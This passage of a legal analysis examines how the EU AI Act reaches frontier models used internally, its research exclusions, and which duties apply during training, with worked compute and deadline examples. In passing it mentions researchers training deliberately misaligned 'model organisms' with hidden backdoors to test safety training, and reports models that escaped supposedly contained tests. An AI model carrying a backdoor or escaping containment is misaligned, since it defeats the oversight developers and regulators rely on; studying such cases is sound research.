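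The Court requires a clear legal basis for penalties, and to impose a fine the Commission must show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company that had a reasoned legal opinion on file in 2026 would therefore have a decent defence against a fine, even if the Court later rejected its interpretation. Each warning from the Commission weakens that defence, and in September 2026 the Commission repeated that internal use may count as placing a model on the market.

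### A US laboratory with no European staff

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco sells an older model in Europe. The laboratory has trained a new model from scratch, with more than 10^25 FLOP, and uses it only to write code and run experiments. All the laboratory's employees work in the United States.

Nobody uses the new system in the Union, so the laboratory has no own use of it there and it has no European deployer. Its output also seems to stay in America. Some of the code it writes may run the service that European customers pay for, but that code runs on the laboratory's servers, and customers see only the older model's output. The argument that Europeans use the new model's output is stronger if it writes a mobile app that they install. But accepting that argument would extend the Act to every foreign software company that writes its code with AI and sells to Europe, which legislators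 can hardly have intended.

That leaves the Commission's ninth example, which could apply because the laboratory uses the new model in a process essential to a service for third parties. The example does not say where the process or the third parties must be. But the Commission also says its examples should be interpreted in line with Article 3(9) and (10), which require supply on the Union market. The laboratory has supplied the older model on that market but not the new one, so the Act probably does not cover the new one.

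The answer could change if the laboratory had the new model review European users' conversations and close accounts that broke its rules. The output would then directly affect people in the Union, so Article 2(1)(c) would probably cover the system. The ninth example would also apply on both of its grounds. The Commission would have a case worth bringing, though it would still have to explain how a model on American servers with only American operators had reached the Union market.

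### The same laboratory with engineers in Dublin

Now suppose the laboratory has a Dublin subsidiary with 40 engineers and gives them the coding agent that contains the new model. They use it to prepare the model's successor, which the laboratory plans to sell.

The agent is now in service in the Union, because the parent has supplied it either to a deployer (the subsidiary) or for the group's own use. Under recital 97, the model inside the agent counts as placed on the market. The exemption is unlikely to apply, since the engineers are developing a product for sale. The laboratory should assume that the Act covers the model and that all the duties for a model with systemic risk apply. It should have appointed a representative in the Union and assessed the model's risks before the Dublin engineers first logged in.

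If the Dublin office had only an accounts team that used the model to reconcile invoices, the laboratory could argue that this work was not essential and affected nobody's rights. It would still have to address the sentence on models with systemic risk. It would also have little reason to take that legal risk for bookkeeping, since the team could use a model already on sale.

If this reading is right, the rules on internal use weigh more heavily on European developers than on the American ones that train most of the largest models. An American laboratory can avoid the rules by withholding new models from its European staff until release, but a developer whose researchers all work in Paris cannot. A rival could also move sensitive research out of the Union and keep all its European customers.

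### An unreleased model whose output everyone can read

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Anyone in Europe could read them and build on the results.

A manuscript is content, so it counts as output. A mathematician in Bonn who relies on one of its lemmas is using that output in the Union. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and OpenAI published the manuscripts worldwide, so it presumably intended them for European mathematicians too. If the research exclusions do not apply, Article 2(1)(c) probably covers the system that produced the manuscripts.

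The consequences would be modest, because a system that writes mathematics is not high-risk, and the most relevant rules, on marking or disclosing AI-generated text, have exceptions.

It is harder to show that the Act covers the model. Readers received proofs but had no access to the model that wrote them, and the Commission's eight examples of supplying a model do not include publishing its output. If OpenAI's staff used the model only outside the Union, recital 97 does not support coverage either, because no system went into service in the Union.

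The Commission could still rely on its ninth example by arguing that the manuscripts were themselves a product for third parties and that running the model was essential to making them. OpenAI would struggle to call the process "purely internal" when its results are public. But it is doubtful that free research papers count as a product, and Article 3(10) still requires supply of the model on the Union market. On these facts, the model is probably outside the Act. The Act would cover it if OpenAI had given European staff access to it for commercial work, or if it shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale in Europe.

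If publishing a model's output placed the model on the market, a developer could trigger the full duties for systemic risk with a single blog post. But the opposite rule would let a company sell reports, designs or software written by its best model without taking on any duties under the Act for the model itself, as long as it kept the model and its operators outside the Union. The ninth example would be most persuasive for paid work of this kind, and the Court might well be more willing to follow the Commission in such a case.

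### What regulators can find out

Even a clear legal answer would be hard to apply. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how regulation handles internal deployment: the scope of the rules is unclear, companies assess compliance at particular moments while internal systems keep changing, and regulators cannot see which internal systems exist or what they do.

The Code of Practice handles changes to a model better than a fixed annual review would. A company that signs it must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools or more computing power for each answer. But the company decides what is material. Kwon and Casper worry that a company may repeatedly fine-tune an internal system and connect it to other systems, judging each step minor even though the steps add up to a material change.

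Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how far such judgements can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The larger problem is that regulators cannot easily see internal models. Customers, journalists and independent testers can examine a product on sale, but outsiders learn about an internal model only when its developer chooses to share information. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a model's capabilities and use to establish jurisdiction, but often cannot demand those facts until they have established it. The Act's early notification duty does not clearly solve this, because the Commission's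 FAQ describes it as applying to models with systemic risk that are "to be placed on the EU market". A company that believes its model will never be placed on that market will not send a notification.

Outside reviewers depend on the companies' goodwill. The four companies in METR's spring exercise could withdraw silently any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

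The Code gives the AI Office one useful source of information about internal use. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and its glossary defines use of a model to include use by the signatory. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

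These passages do not extend the Act to internal models, since the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Companies also do not have to file a separate report on a purely internal model, because they owe these reports when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for internal models the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. But the report on a released model may mention an unreleased one used to develop it. The AI Office can then ask what the unreleased model is, where staff use it and whether anyone in the Union has access. A laboratory that sells nothing in Europe does not have to file such a report.

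## Applying the two research exclusions

A developer whose model would otherwise fall under the EU AI Act may claim that it was only doing research. Article 2 contains two research exclusions, which people often treat as one. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service.

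Article 2(6) covers AI that scientists use as a tool, while Article 2(8) covers the work of building AI. One of Pistillo's examples is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies, so that researchers could study how brain and body produce behaviour. Article 2(6) still applies to that model once it is finished and in daily use. A team that spends six months training a commercial chatbot cannot use Article 2(6), but Article 2(8) covers its work until the chatbot goes into use. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the "scientific-use exemption" and Article 2(8) the "development-phase exemption".

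The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has its own research exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the definition in full.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) | Article 3(63) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is excluded | Systems and models, with their output | Work on a system or model | Models, from the definition of "general-purpose AI model" |
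| Must the research be scientific? | Yes, and nothing else | No | No |
| When it stops applying | When the AI serves another purpose | At market placement or first use | At market placement |
| Effect | The whole Act is out | The whole Act is out, except for tests in real-world conditions | Only the duties for general-purpose models are out |

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) questions whether the two research exclusions in Article 2 cover general-purpose models, because both refer only to "AI models". This doubt seems unfounded, since the Act's duties for models apply only to providers of general-purpose models, and the word "models" in the exclusions would have almost no effect if it did not cover them.

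### What "specifically" and "sole" require

Article 2(6) sets two conditions, one about why the developer built the AI and one about how people use it. According to Meszaros and colleagues, the AI is exempt if both purposes are purely scientific. If people use it for anything else, it is not exempt, whatever the developer first intended. It is unclear whether AI built for another purpose but used only for science is exempt.

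Meszaros and colleagues give two examples of that case. In their view, a university that buys a commercial tool for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only in research gets no exemption. They are unsure about a hospital team that sets out to build a melanoma detector for patients, changes its mind halfway and finishes it as a research tool. The hospital has the stronger claim to an exemption because its team completed the system for research, whereas the university's tool was developed as a product throughout.

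Frontier developers will find "specifically" the harder condition to meet, because a company rarely trains a general-purpose model only for science. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts is an example. Proving theorems is science, and Article 2(6) also covers output, so OpenAI could argue that the model, the system and the manuscripts are all exempt if it trained the model only to do mathematics. The exemption would not apply if OpenAI gave the problems to a general model that it also meant to turn into a product, because that model would not have been developed specifically for science.

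A company might try to get round this by building a research-only system on top of a general model. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, which could mean that each qualifies or fails separately. Even if only the system were exempt, the company might still gain a good deal, because the Commission's main argument for covering internal models depends on a system going into service. If the Act does not apply to the system, it is hard to see how that system could place the model on the market. No court has considered this argument, which would help only a company that kept the model out of every other tool.

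The word "sole" in Article 2(6) rules out mixed use, so a model that runs biology experiments and also drafts marketing copy falls outside the exclusion. Recital 109 would also exempt people who merely use a general-purpose model for scientific research, but a recital cannot widen the article. Intentions also change, and Meszaros and colleagues point out that the original ones can be hard to prove. A laboratory that hopes to rely on Article 2(6) should therefore record the model's purpose before training starts and keep logs of how people used it.

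Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering only the act of putting AI into service, so a researcher who uploads a model to a public repository may lose the exemption. Meszaros and colleagues instead assume that it also covers AI placed on the market solely for research. The wording favours the narrower reading, although the result is awkward for a field whose leading conferences encourage authors to publish code and models. Wernick and Meding suggest labelling uploads as intended for research only, but concede that this does not work well for general-purpose models.

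### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define scientific research. In recital 25, legislators contrast it with "product-oriented research, testing and development", which the Act exempts only until the product goes on the market or into service. Kostov (2026) likewise reads "sole purpose" as separating research done for science from more product-oriented research. Under the same recital, "any other AI system that may be used" for research and development remains subject to the Act.

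To distinguish the two kinds of research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which draws a similar distinction and relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency considers conditions controlled if there are measures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. REACH defines product and process-oriented research as scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further. According to the agency's guidance, this includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a full-size factory.

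Pistillo takes two tests from this, one of scale (whether the work stays in something like a laboratory) and one of purpose (whether it aims at knowledge or at a better product). On these tests, studying the internal workings of a small model is scientific, while working to use the company's chips more fully, or to find training methods that fix weaknesses in its current systems, is product-oriented.

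The scale test does not transfer well to AI. Pistillo acknowledges that scientific projects can be enormous, as at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and that advanced AI might be most useful on projects of that size. The tonne limit also restricts how much of a chemical can reach people, but a compute limit would not control exposure to a model in the same way, because one stolen copy of its weights can be duplicated many times. The Act does not set a compute limit for research. The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful. A laboratory that isolates a model from the internet and restricts who can use it has a better claim to be doing an experiment than one that gives the model to every employee.

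The purpose test is closer to the wording of Article 2(6), but basic findings also feed into products. Pistillo imagines an AI system that devises and tests a new way for models to learn, which its developer then adopts for the next generation. If any later commercial benefit counted against the research, a company could hardly do science, but ignoring all such benefits would let it call most of its product development science, because much of that work also produces general knowledge. A workable compromise is to ask what would have counted as success when the project began. A team was probably doing science if a clear negative result would have satisfied it, but it was developing a product if the project would have failed unless the next model improved.

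The AI Act does not refer to REACH, so a court could ignore the analogy. The analogy mainly helps a company and a regulator identify facts to argue about.

### The broader idea of research in data-protection law

Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, criticised the Act's exemptions in a 2025 article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. According to a University of Tübingen summary, her main complaint is that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers cannot tell when their work falls under the Act. Finck called for clearer guidance on how to interpret them.

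Finck's article also draws a parallel with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which takes a much broader view of research. Under its recital 159, scientific research includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, proposed a more detailed test in April 2026. The draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), lists six factors:

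- a methodical approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new to science

Research that meets all six criteria is presumed to be scientific, even if it also serves commercial interests. One of the board's examples is a start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative AI. The project passes an ethical review and ends in a peer-reviewed paper, and the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its own customers' purchases to plan its marketing fails the test.

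There are good reasons not to apply the GDPR's definition to Article 2(6). Unlike Article 2(6), the GDPR does not require science to be the sole purpose. Research status under the GDPR also relaxes only certain rules, such as limits on how long an organisation may keep data, and the organisation must adopt safeguards in return. Article 2(6) lifts the entire AI Act and requires no safeguards. A broad definition is therefore easier to justify in the GDPR than in Article 2(6).

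The six factors could still serve as evidence, but they would not help a frontier laboratory much, because its most valuable research is often secret. The EDPB accepts limits on publication to protect trade secrets, but expects researchers to share their results with someone outside, now or later. Research that a company does only to get ahead of its rivals and never intends to disclose would have trouble qualifying even under the GDPR.

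In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a definition of "scientific research" to the GDPR, as Tampere University noted in its response to the draft guidelines. A company could cite such a definition in an argument about the AI Act, but the argument might not succeed.

### When "prior to" ends

Article 2(8) requires no scientific purpose, so commercial developers will use it more than the other research exclusion. It covers work on a system or model only until that system or model is placed on the market or first used, which can happen earlier than expected with a frontier model.

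Suppose a laboratory finishes pre-training a new model in March, gives its Dublin engineers a coding agent built on an unfinished version in April, and starts selling the model in June. The Act excludes the work in March. In April the laboratory puts the agent into service in the Union, which ends the exclusion for the agent and, if the Commission is right about internal use, probably for the model too. By June the laboratory can no longer rely on the exclusion for either.

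This sequence is realistic. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that it released several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff during late-stage training, for provisional use as well as evaluation. A company cannot keep the exclusion just by calling a version provisional. It would have to show that staff were testing the version and not relying on it to do their work.

Article 2(8) is harder to apply to updates. In September, the same laboratory trains an improved version from the same pre-training run. The European Commission treats every version from one large run as a single model. On that view, the model has been on the market since June at the latest, so work on the September version comes after placement and Article 2(8) does not cover it. The laboratory might argue that the exclusion starts afresh because nobody has supplied the new version to anyone. Under the Commission's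 approach, a developer that updates a model every few weeks could rely on Article 2(8) only for the first version from each run.

The Court of Justice might not go that far, because the single-model rule comes from non-binding guidelines. But a developer that uses the rule to claim the transitional period for a new version will find it hard to persuade the Commission that the version is a different model under Article 2(8).

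The exception in Article 3(63) also ends at market placement, so it has the same problem. Recital 97 may narrow it further. Wernick and Meding read the recital to mean that a model with systemic risk is exempt from the duties before placement only if research, development and prototyping are its sole purpose. The article does not contain this condition.

This does not settle which duties a provider has for the earlier period once the exclusion has ended. A few duties may also apply before release, despite Article 2(8).

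### Testing in real-world conditions

The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition mentions systems but not models.

A developer could argue from this that tests of a model never count as testing in real-world conditions. But Article 2(8) covers both systems and models, so its last sentence should arguably limit the exclusion for both. A model that can act in the outside world is already part of a system, which makes the dispute less important.

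But losing the exclusion does not by itself create a duty. For a high-risk system, the developer must either meet the Act's conditions for real-world tests, which include a written plan, or test inside a regulatory sandbox supervised by an authority. Those conditions do not apply to an ordinary coding agent, and the duties for the model inside it still depend on whether the model has been placed on the market. The sentence that removes the exclusion was plainly written for products like medical software, and it gives regulators little basis to act against an ordinary test of a frontier agent.

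The Act also leaves "real-world conditions" undefined. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a diagnostic system that listens in a hospital room and sends data to the laboratory without showing doctors anything. They think this may count as real-world testing, because the system is performing its intended task on real patients, whereas a check of its microphones would not. They also warn about "simulations" that developers feed with live data. AI companies face a similar question when they train agents on copies of websites. An agent that books imaginary flights on a copy is in a simulated environment, unless the copy passes its requests through to the airline.

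The definition describes planned tests. According to MLex (2026), it was unclear in September 2026 how the rule applied to models that had escaped from supposedly contained tests that summer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called on the Commission to clarify its position.

### Five activities

Assume that a company that already sells one model in the EU carries out each of these activities at its office in Paris.

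Interpretability research, the study of what computations a model performs, is the easiest case when the model is small. OpenAI, for example, trained models with an architecture similar to the old GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the internal computations easier to separate. Article 2(6) excludes such a model because the company built it for an experiment and has no other use for it. The model would probably be too small to count as general-purpose anyway. If the team studied the company's flagship model instead, Article 2(6) would not apply, because the company did not develop that model for science. But the study would not add to the duties the company already has for it.

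A deliberately misaligned research model is probably excluded too. Researchers train such models, which they call "model organisms", to reproduce a fault under controlled conditions. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, they gave a model a hidden backdoor and then checked whether safety training removed it. The exclusion is harder to claim when the team starts from a copy of a model on sale, because the Commission could say that the company developed that model as a product. The better view is that the extra training had a purely scientific purpose and produced a model that no customer would receive. The company should keep the copy isolated and delete it or store it securely afterwards. If it also used the copy to check the monitoring software for its next release, that would be product testing and would greatly weaken its claim to a sole scientific purpose.

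An automated AI researcher that helps build a company's next commercial model is not excluded once staff are using it. Its purpose is product development, and it usually runs on a general model that the company did not develop specifically for science. Article 2(8) is confusing here because the whole project is research. It covers the work on the next model, which has not been released, but not the agent doing that work, which is already in service. It also covers the agent while the company is still building and evaluating it. An agent that a university built solely to investigate how neural networks learn might qualify under Article 2(6), although Pistillo raises the possibility that "scientific research" does not include research on AI, which would be a strange reading because computer science is a science.

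Red-teaming a release candidate falls under Article 2(8) if the candidate comes from a new pre-training run and is not yet in use. Article 2(6) does not cover it, because the company is testing whether it can sell the model. Article 2(8) should still apply if the company brings in outside testers, provided they follow its instructions and do not use the model for their own business. If the candidate is an update of a model already on sale, however, the Commission's single-model rule suggests that Article 2(8) no longer applies. Article 2(8) may also not cover a test in which an agent attacks live websites, because the test then extends beyond a simulated environment.

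A pilot with outside users is usually not excluded from the Act. If 30 French companies use a new model for their own work for three months, the developer has placed it on the EU market, even if everyone signs a form calling the pilot a test. The Article 2(8) exclusion stopped applying when the first company got access. Calling the pilot a real-world test would not change this, because the exclusion does not cover those tests.

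A usability study in which 20 volunteers try set tasks under supervision at the Paris office is much closer to laboratory testing, and the company could reasonably rely on Article 2(8). The company could also run the full pilot in Canada, in which case the model would not reach the EU market. If the Canadian users keep the output in Canada, the Act does not apply to the pilot merely because the company will later use what it learned to sell the model in France. Meszaros and colleagues consider testing abroad a possible way around the Act but expect it to fail because, in their view, the Act covers any system that affects people in the EU. Article 2(1) is narrower than that.

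## Working out which duties apply during training

A developer whose model is still in training can cite Article 2(8), which excludes development work before release. But some duties for models with systemic risk seem to begin before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and a provider usually learns this from its own training plan. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of the model.

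The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from when experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, says that Article 2(8) applies "as a general matter", but that some duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. The Commission promised to clarify this later, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines of July 2025.

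### What the recitals, guidelines and Code add

Recital 112 gives the reason for early notice. Training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold (text reproduced in *Recital 112* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The notice helps the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market (Recital 112, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Early notice matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because safeguards are harder to add after publication.

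Recital 114 concerns the risk duties in Article 55. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists among them a duty to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The recital also calls for appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The European Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs come before the lifecycle, and fine-tuning falls within it. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout the lifecycle.

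The Code of Practice is more specific about duties during training. Signatories recognise in recital (a) of its Safety and Security Chapter that a model's lifecycle includes development before it reaches the market. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points and complete a full risk assessment before release. They can define the trigger points by time, training compute or stage of development. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with development only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk during training would therefore have to address it before continuing.

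The Code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it cannot settle when the Act begins to apply.

### Three ways to read the Act together

On a placement-only reading, a developer has no duties until it places the model on the EU market. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes this view in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. It cites Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before placement. The definition of a provider also supports this reading, because a company is strictly not a provider until it places a model on the market. Recital 97, as Pistillo quotes it, applies the duties "once" models are on the market.

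This reading can partly explain the provisions that seem to contradict it. A model already on sale might pass 10^25 FLOP through further training, so its provider could learn in advance that it "will" do so. The development in Article 55(1)(b) could likewise mean work on updates. But recital 112 is hard to explain this way, because the AI Office cannot use a notice to anticipate a release that has already happened. Article 54 also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative before placing a model on the market, so the Act sometimes calls a company a provider before it has released anything.

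On one reading, the duties apply during training to any model that the developer intends to place on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's position is that duties apply from the start of the pre-training run. The guidelines support this reading well, because in them the Commission asked providers that were training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, "with a view to placing" it on the market, to notify it within two weeks of that date.

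When the duties start is less clear than the summary suggests. The lifecycle begins on the first day of the run, but the Commission also says that the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment a model meets the conditions for that class. If a developer relies on the compute presumption, that moment comes partway through the run. Article 2(8) poses a greater difficulty, because it would exclude little of the work on the largest models if all of Article 55 applied from then on. Defenders of this reading can answer that a specific rule prevails over a general one. That argument works best for Article 52, since sending a notice does not restrict anybody's research.

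On a look-back reading, the duties arise when the provider places the model on the market, but they require it to account for what it did before then. Product-safety law often works this way. For example, a toymaker must have analysed the hazards of a design by the time it sells the toy. Article 53 fits this reading because it requires documentation of training and testing that a provider can hardly write without records made at the time. Recital 114 also fits because it calls for evaluation before release.

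Article 55(1)(b) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the look-back reading, because an assessment on release day comes too late if a model can cause harm during training. However, the article refers to systemic risks "including their sources", and the Act defines systemic risks as ones that can spread at scale across the value chain. This wording fits poisoned training data, which might give a model a hidden flaw that later affects thousands of customers, better than a laboratory accident. Risks that "stem from the development" may therefore mainly be those that begin in training and cause harm after release.

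The look-back reading fits Article 52 poorly, because a company that owed no notice in February would be in breach in July for not having sent one.

It is probably best to treat the duties separately. The Article 52 duty to notify should apply during training, because the article expressly refers to a threshold that a model has not yet reached, and giving notice is a small burden. Articles 53 and 55 contain no equally clear words to override Article 2(8), so a court could reasonably hold that their duties begin when a model is placed on the market and then cover its earlier development. The Commission goes further and lists the duties in both articles among those that pertain to development. A developer planning a European release should follow the Commission's view anyway, because it will need the same records and risk assessments at launch.

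### What the AI Office can do before training ends

Under the placement-only reading, the AI Office can only ask developers to cooperate. The Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, but *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. An official told Bertuzzi that this information included the mandatory dataset summary.

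Reading the duties as applying during training would let the AI Office use its enforcement powers on an unfinished model. The office could ask for a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and test it. It would probably talk to the company first, since Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

Even then, the AI Office probably could not stop a training run. Its strongest powers are to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and all of these concern the market. It can also require measures to reduce risk, and might argue that pausing training is such a measure. The provider would reply that the Act does not require approval to train a model.

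Under the look-back reading, the office must wait until after release to ask how the provider handled risks in development, and to fine the provider if it did not assess them. A developer that expects to release in Europe has reason to prepare for those questions, but one that may never release there has much less reason to.

If only Article 52 applies during training, the AI Office learns little more than that the model exists. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and how the provider estimated it, but not for the safety plan or the release date. A provider that argues its model presents no systemic risk has to explain more, so the AI Office may learn more from it than from a provider that accepts the classification. The Commission wants its benchmark results or forecasts, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture,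 the number of parameters and the expected use of tools.

A developer may worry that notifying the Commission will reveal a secret project. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but also to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission could presumably leave an unannounced model off the list until its developer made it public.

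### A training run with dates

Suppose a developer has a cluster that delivers 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The Commission accepts the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed in use. About 16,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips would deliver this much, using the peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and the 50% utilisation in one of the Commission's examples.

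At that speed, the time needed to reach each total is:

- 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days
- 5 × 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

The developer plans to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It can check this figure from the model's design, because training compute for many large language models is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

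Management approves the plan on 1 February and training starts on 1 March. The run passes 10^25 floating-point operations on 15 March and ends around 12 May. The company intends to launch the model in the EU on 1 July.

The notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts, because the company knew on 1 February that the model would pass the threshold. Counting from the day the run passed 10^25 would wrongly put the deadline at 29 March, six weeks late. The Commission asks providers to estimate compute before the run starts, but a company that has already approved the budget cannot extend the deadline by delaying that estimate.

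The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates. Here the true figure could lie between 3.5 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold either way. The margin does matter for a planned run of 8 × 10^24, which could turn out to use 1.04 × 10^25. The initial estimate would not require the company to notify the Commission, but the Commission expects it to watch its usage closely and notify as soon as it learns that the total will pass the threshold.

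If a developer starts from the weights of an older model, the compute used to train those weights counts too. If that model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the cluster would pass the threshold in less than nine days.

The table applies the three readings to the planned run, assuming that nobody uses the model internally in the EU.

| Outcome | Placement-only | Training-time | Look-back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
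| EU launch on 1 July | All duties start on 1 July | Notice by 15 February, risk duties from March | Duties start on 1 July and cover earlier development |
| Company cancels the launch in June | None | Notice by 15 February, risk duties from March until at least the cancellation | None |
| Company plans from the start to launch only outside the EU | None | None | None |

### If the model comes out on schedule

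With a launch on 1 July, the readings differ less in practice than in law, because the developer needs a finished evaluation by that day under all of them. It will have to do most of that work in May and June. The main difference is whether it also had to check the model in March and April. A signatory of the Code might have set trigger points at 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which this cluster reaches after about 29 and 58 days.

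If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may itself designate the model and fine the provider. It then treats the systemic-risk duties as having applied since the model met the conditions. In the example, the duties could apply from 15 March, even if the Commission discovered the model in August. By contrast, a designation based on a model's equivalent capabilities or impact takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider.

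If Article 55 applied from 15 March, the provider could be in breach for more than three months before launch. If it applied only once the model was placed on the market, the Commission could still penalise the provider for the missing notice, but would have to base any complaint about risk assessment on what the provider had done by 1 July.

### If the developer shelves the model

Now suppose the company cancels the launch in June because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

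If the model came from its own pre-training run and nobody used it in the EU, the company never had any duties for it under the placement-only and look-back readings. The Act would not have required the company to run the tests that led it to stop, or to report the results to the AI Office.

Under the training-time reading, the company had to notify the Commission by 15 February and then manage the risks of development. The Commission has not explained what happens to those duties when a developer gives up on a release. If they depend on the intention to release, they should end when the developer drops that intention, even though the weights still exist and researchers may go on working with them. The duties would continue for a developer that plans to fix the model and sell it later.

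Internal use could change the answer. The Commission's questions and answers exempt a model used for purely internal processes only if it meets the two conditions in the later guidelines and also does not have systemic risk. If the Commission still holds that view, and the company gave staff in the Union a tool built on the shelved model, the model was on the market even if customers never saw it. That interpretation would cover many shelved models, because developers often use a model in-house before deciding whether to release it. It would also follow the last part of recital 97 more closely than the guidelines do.

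The answer also changes if the shelved model shares a pre-training run with another version, which their names may not reveal. If an earlier version from the same run was already on sale in Europe, the Commission would regard the shelved one as part of a model on the market, and the duties would have applied during its later training under all three readings. If the company instead fixes the problems and releases a later version from that run in November, under the look-back reading it would have to take the failed tests into account as part of the development history. An official investigating a shelved model should therefore ask about the pre-training run before asking why the developer cancelled the release.

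### If the developer avoids the EU

The condition that a provider intends to release the model in Europe comes from the definition of a provider and from the Commission's descriptions of the duty to notify, not from Article 52 itself. The Commission includes the condition in its General FAQ but omits it from a later FAQ on enforcement, where it states that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". Taken literally, that would include a model meant only for American customers, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act's limits on scope.

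A developer that plans from the start to keep its model out of the EU therefore has a good argument that it owes no notice. This could be true even if it trains the model in Paris, because Article 2(1)(a) depends on where a provider places a model on the market, not where the model is trained. The developer would still have to check whether its own staff's use of the model counted as placing it on the market.

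The Act works badly when a company changes its plans. Suppose the company in the example launches only in the United States on 1 July, decides on 1 October to admit European customers, and admits them on 5 October. If the notice period starts when the company forms that intention, it ends on 15 October, ten days after the European launch. Article 52 also requires notice "without delay", so the company should send it well before the period ends, but the article sets no minimum gap between notice and release. The AI Office could therefore have only a few days before the European launch to consider a model that finished training in May.

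The company's other duties would apply before the notice period ended. It would need its evaluation and, if based outside the EU, its representative in place by 5 October. But it could not test checkpoints from March that it had deleted.

A developer might also try to postpone the duty to notify by saying it has not decided whether to sell the model in Europe. The Commission would then have to infer the intention from launch plans, contracts with European customers or the company's past releases. If the company sold its last four models in Europe, the AI Office would have good reason to assume it meant to sell the fifth there too. It should notify, since notifying takes little work and does not itself place the model on the market.

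### Later snapshots of the same model

Suppose that in September, after the July launch, the developer trains an improved snapshot from the same pre-training run. Under the Commission's single-model rule, a new name does not by itself require a new notice, but the provider must keep the documentation up to date and continue assessing systemic risk. Because the model is already on the market, the AI Office can use its powers during the September training under any of the three readings.

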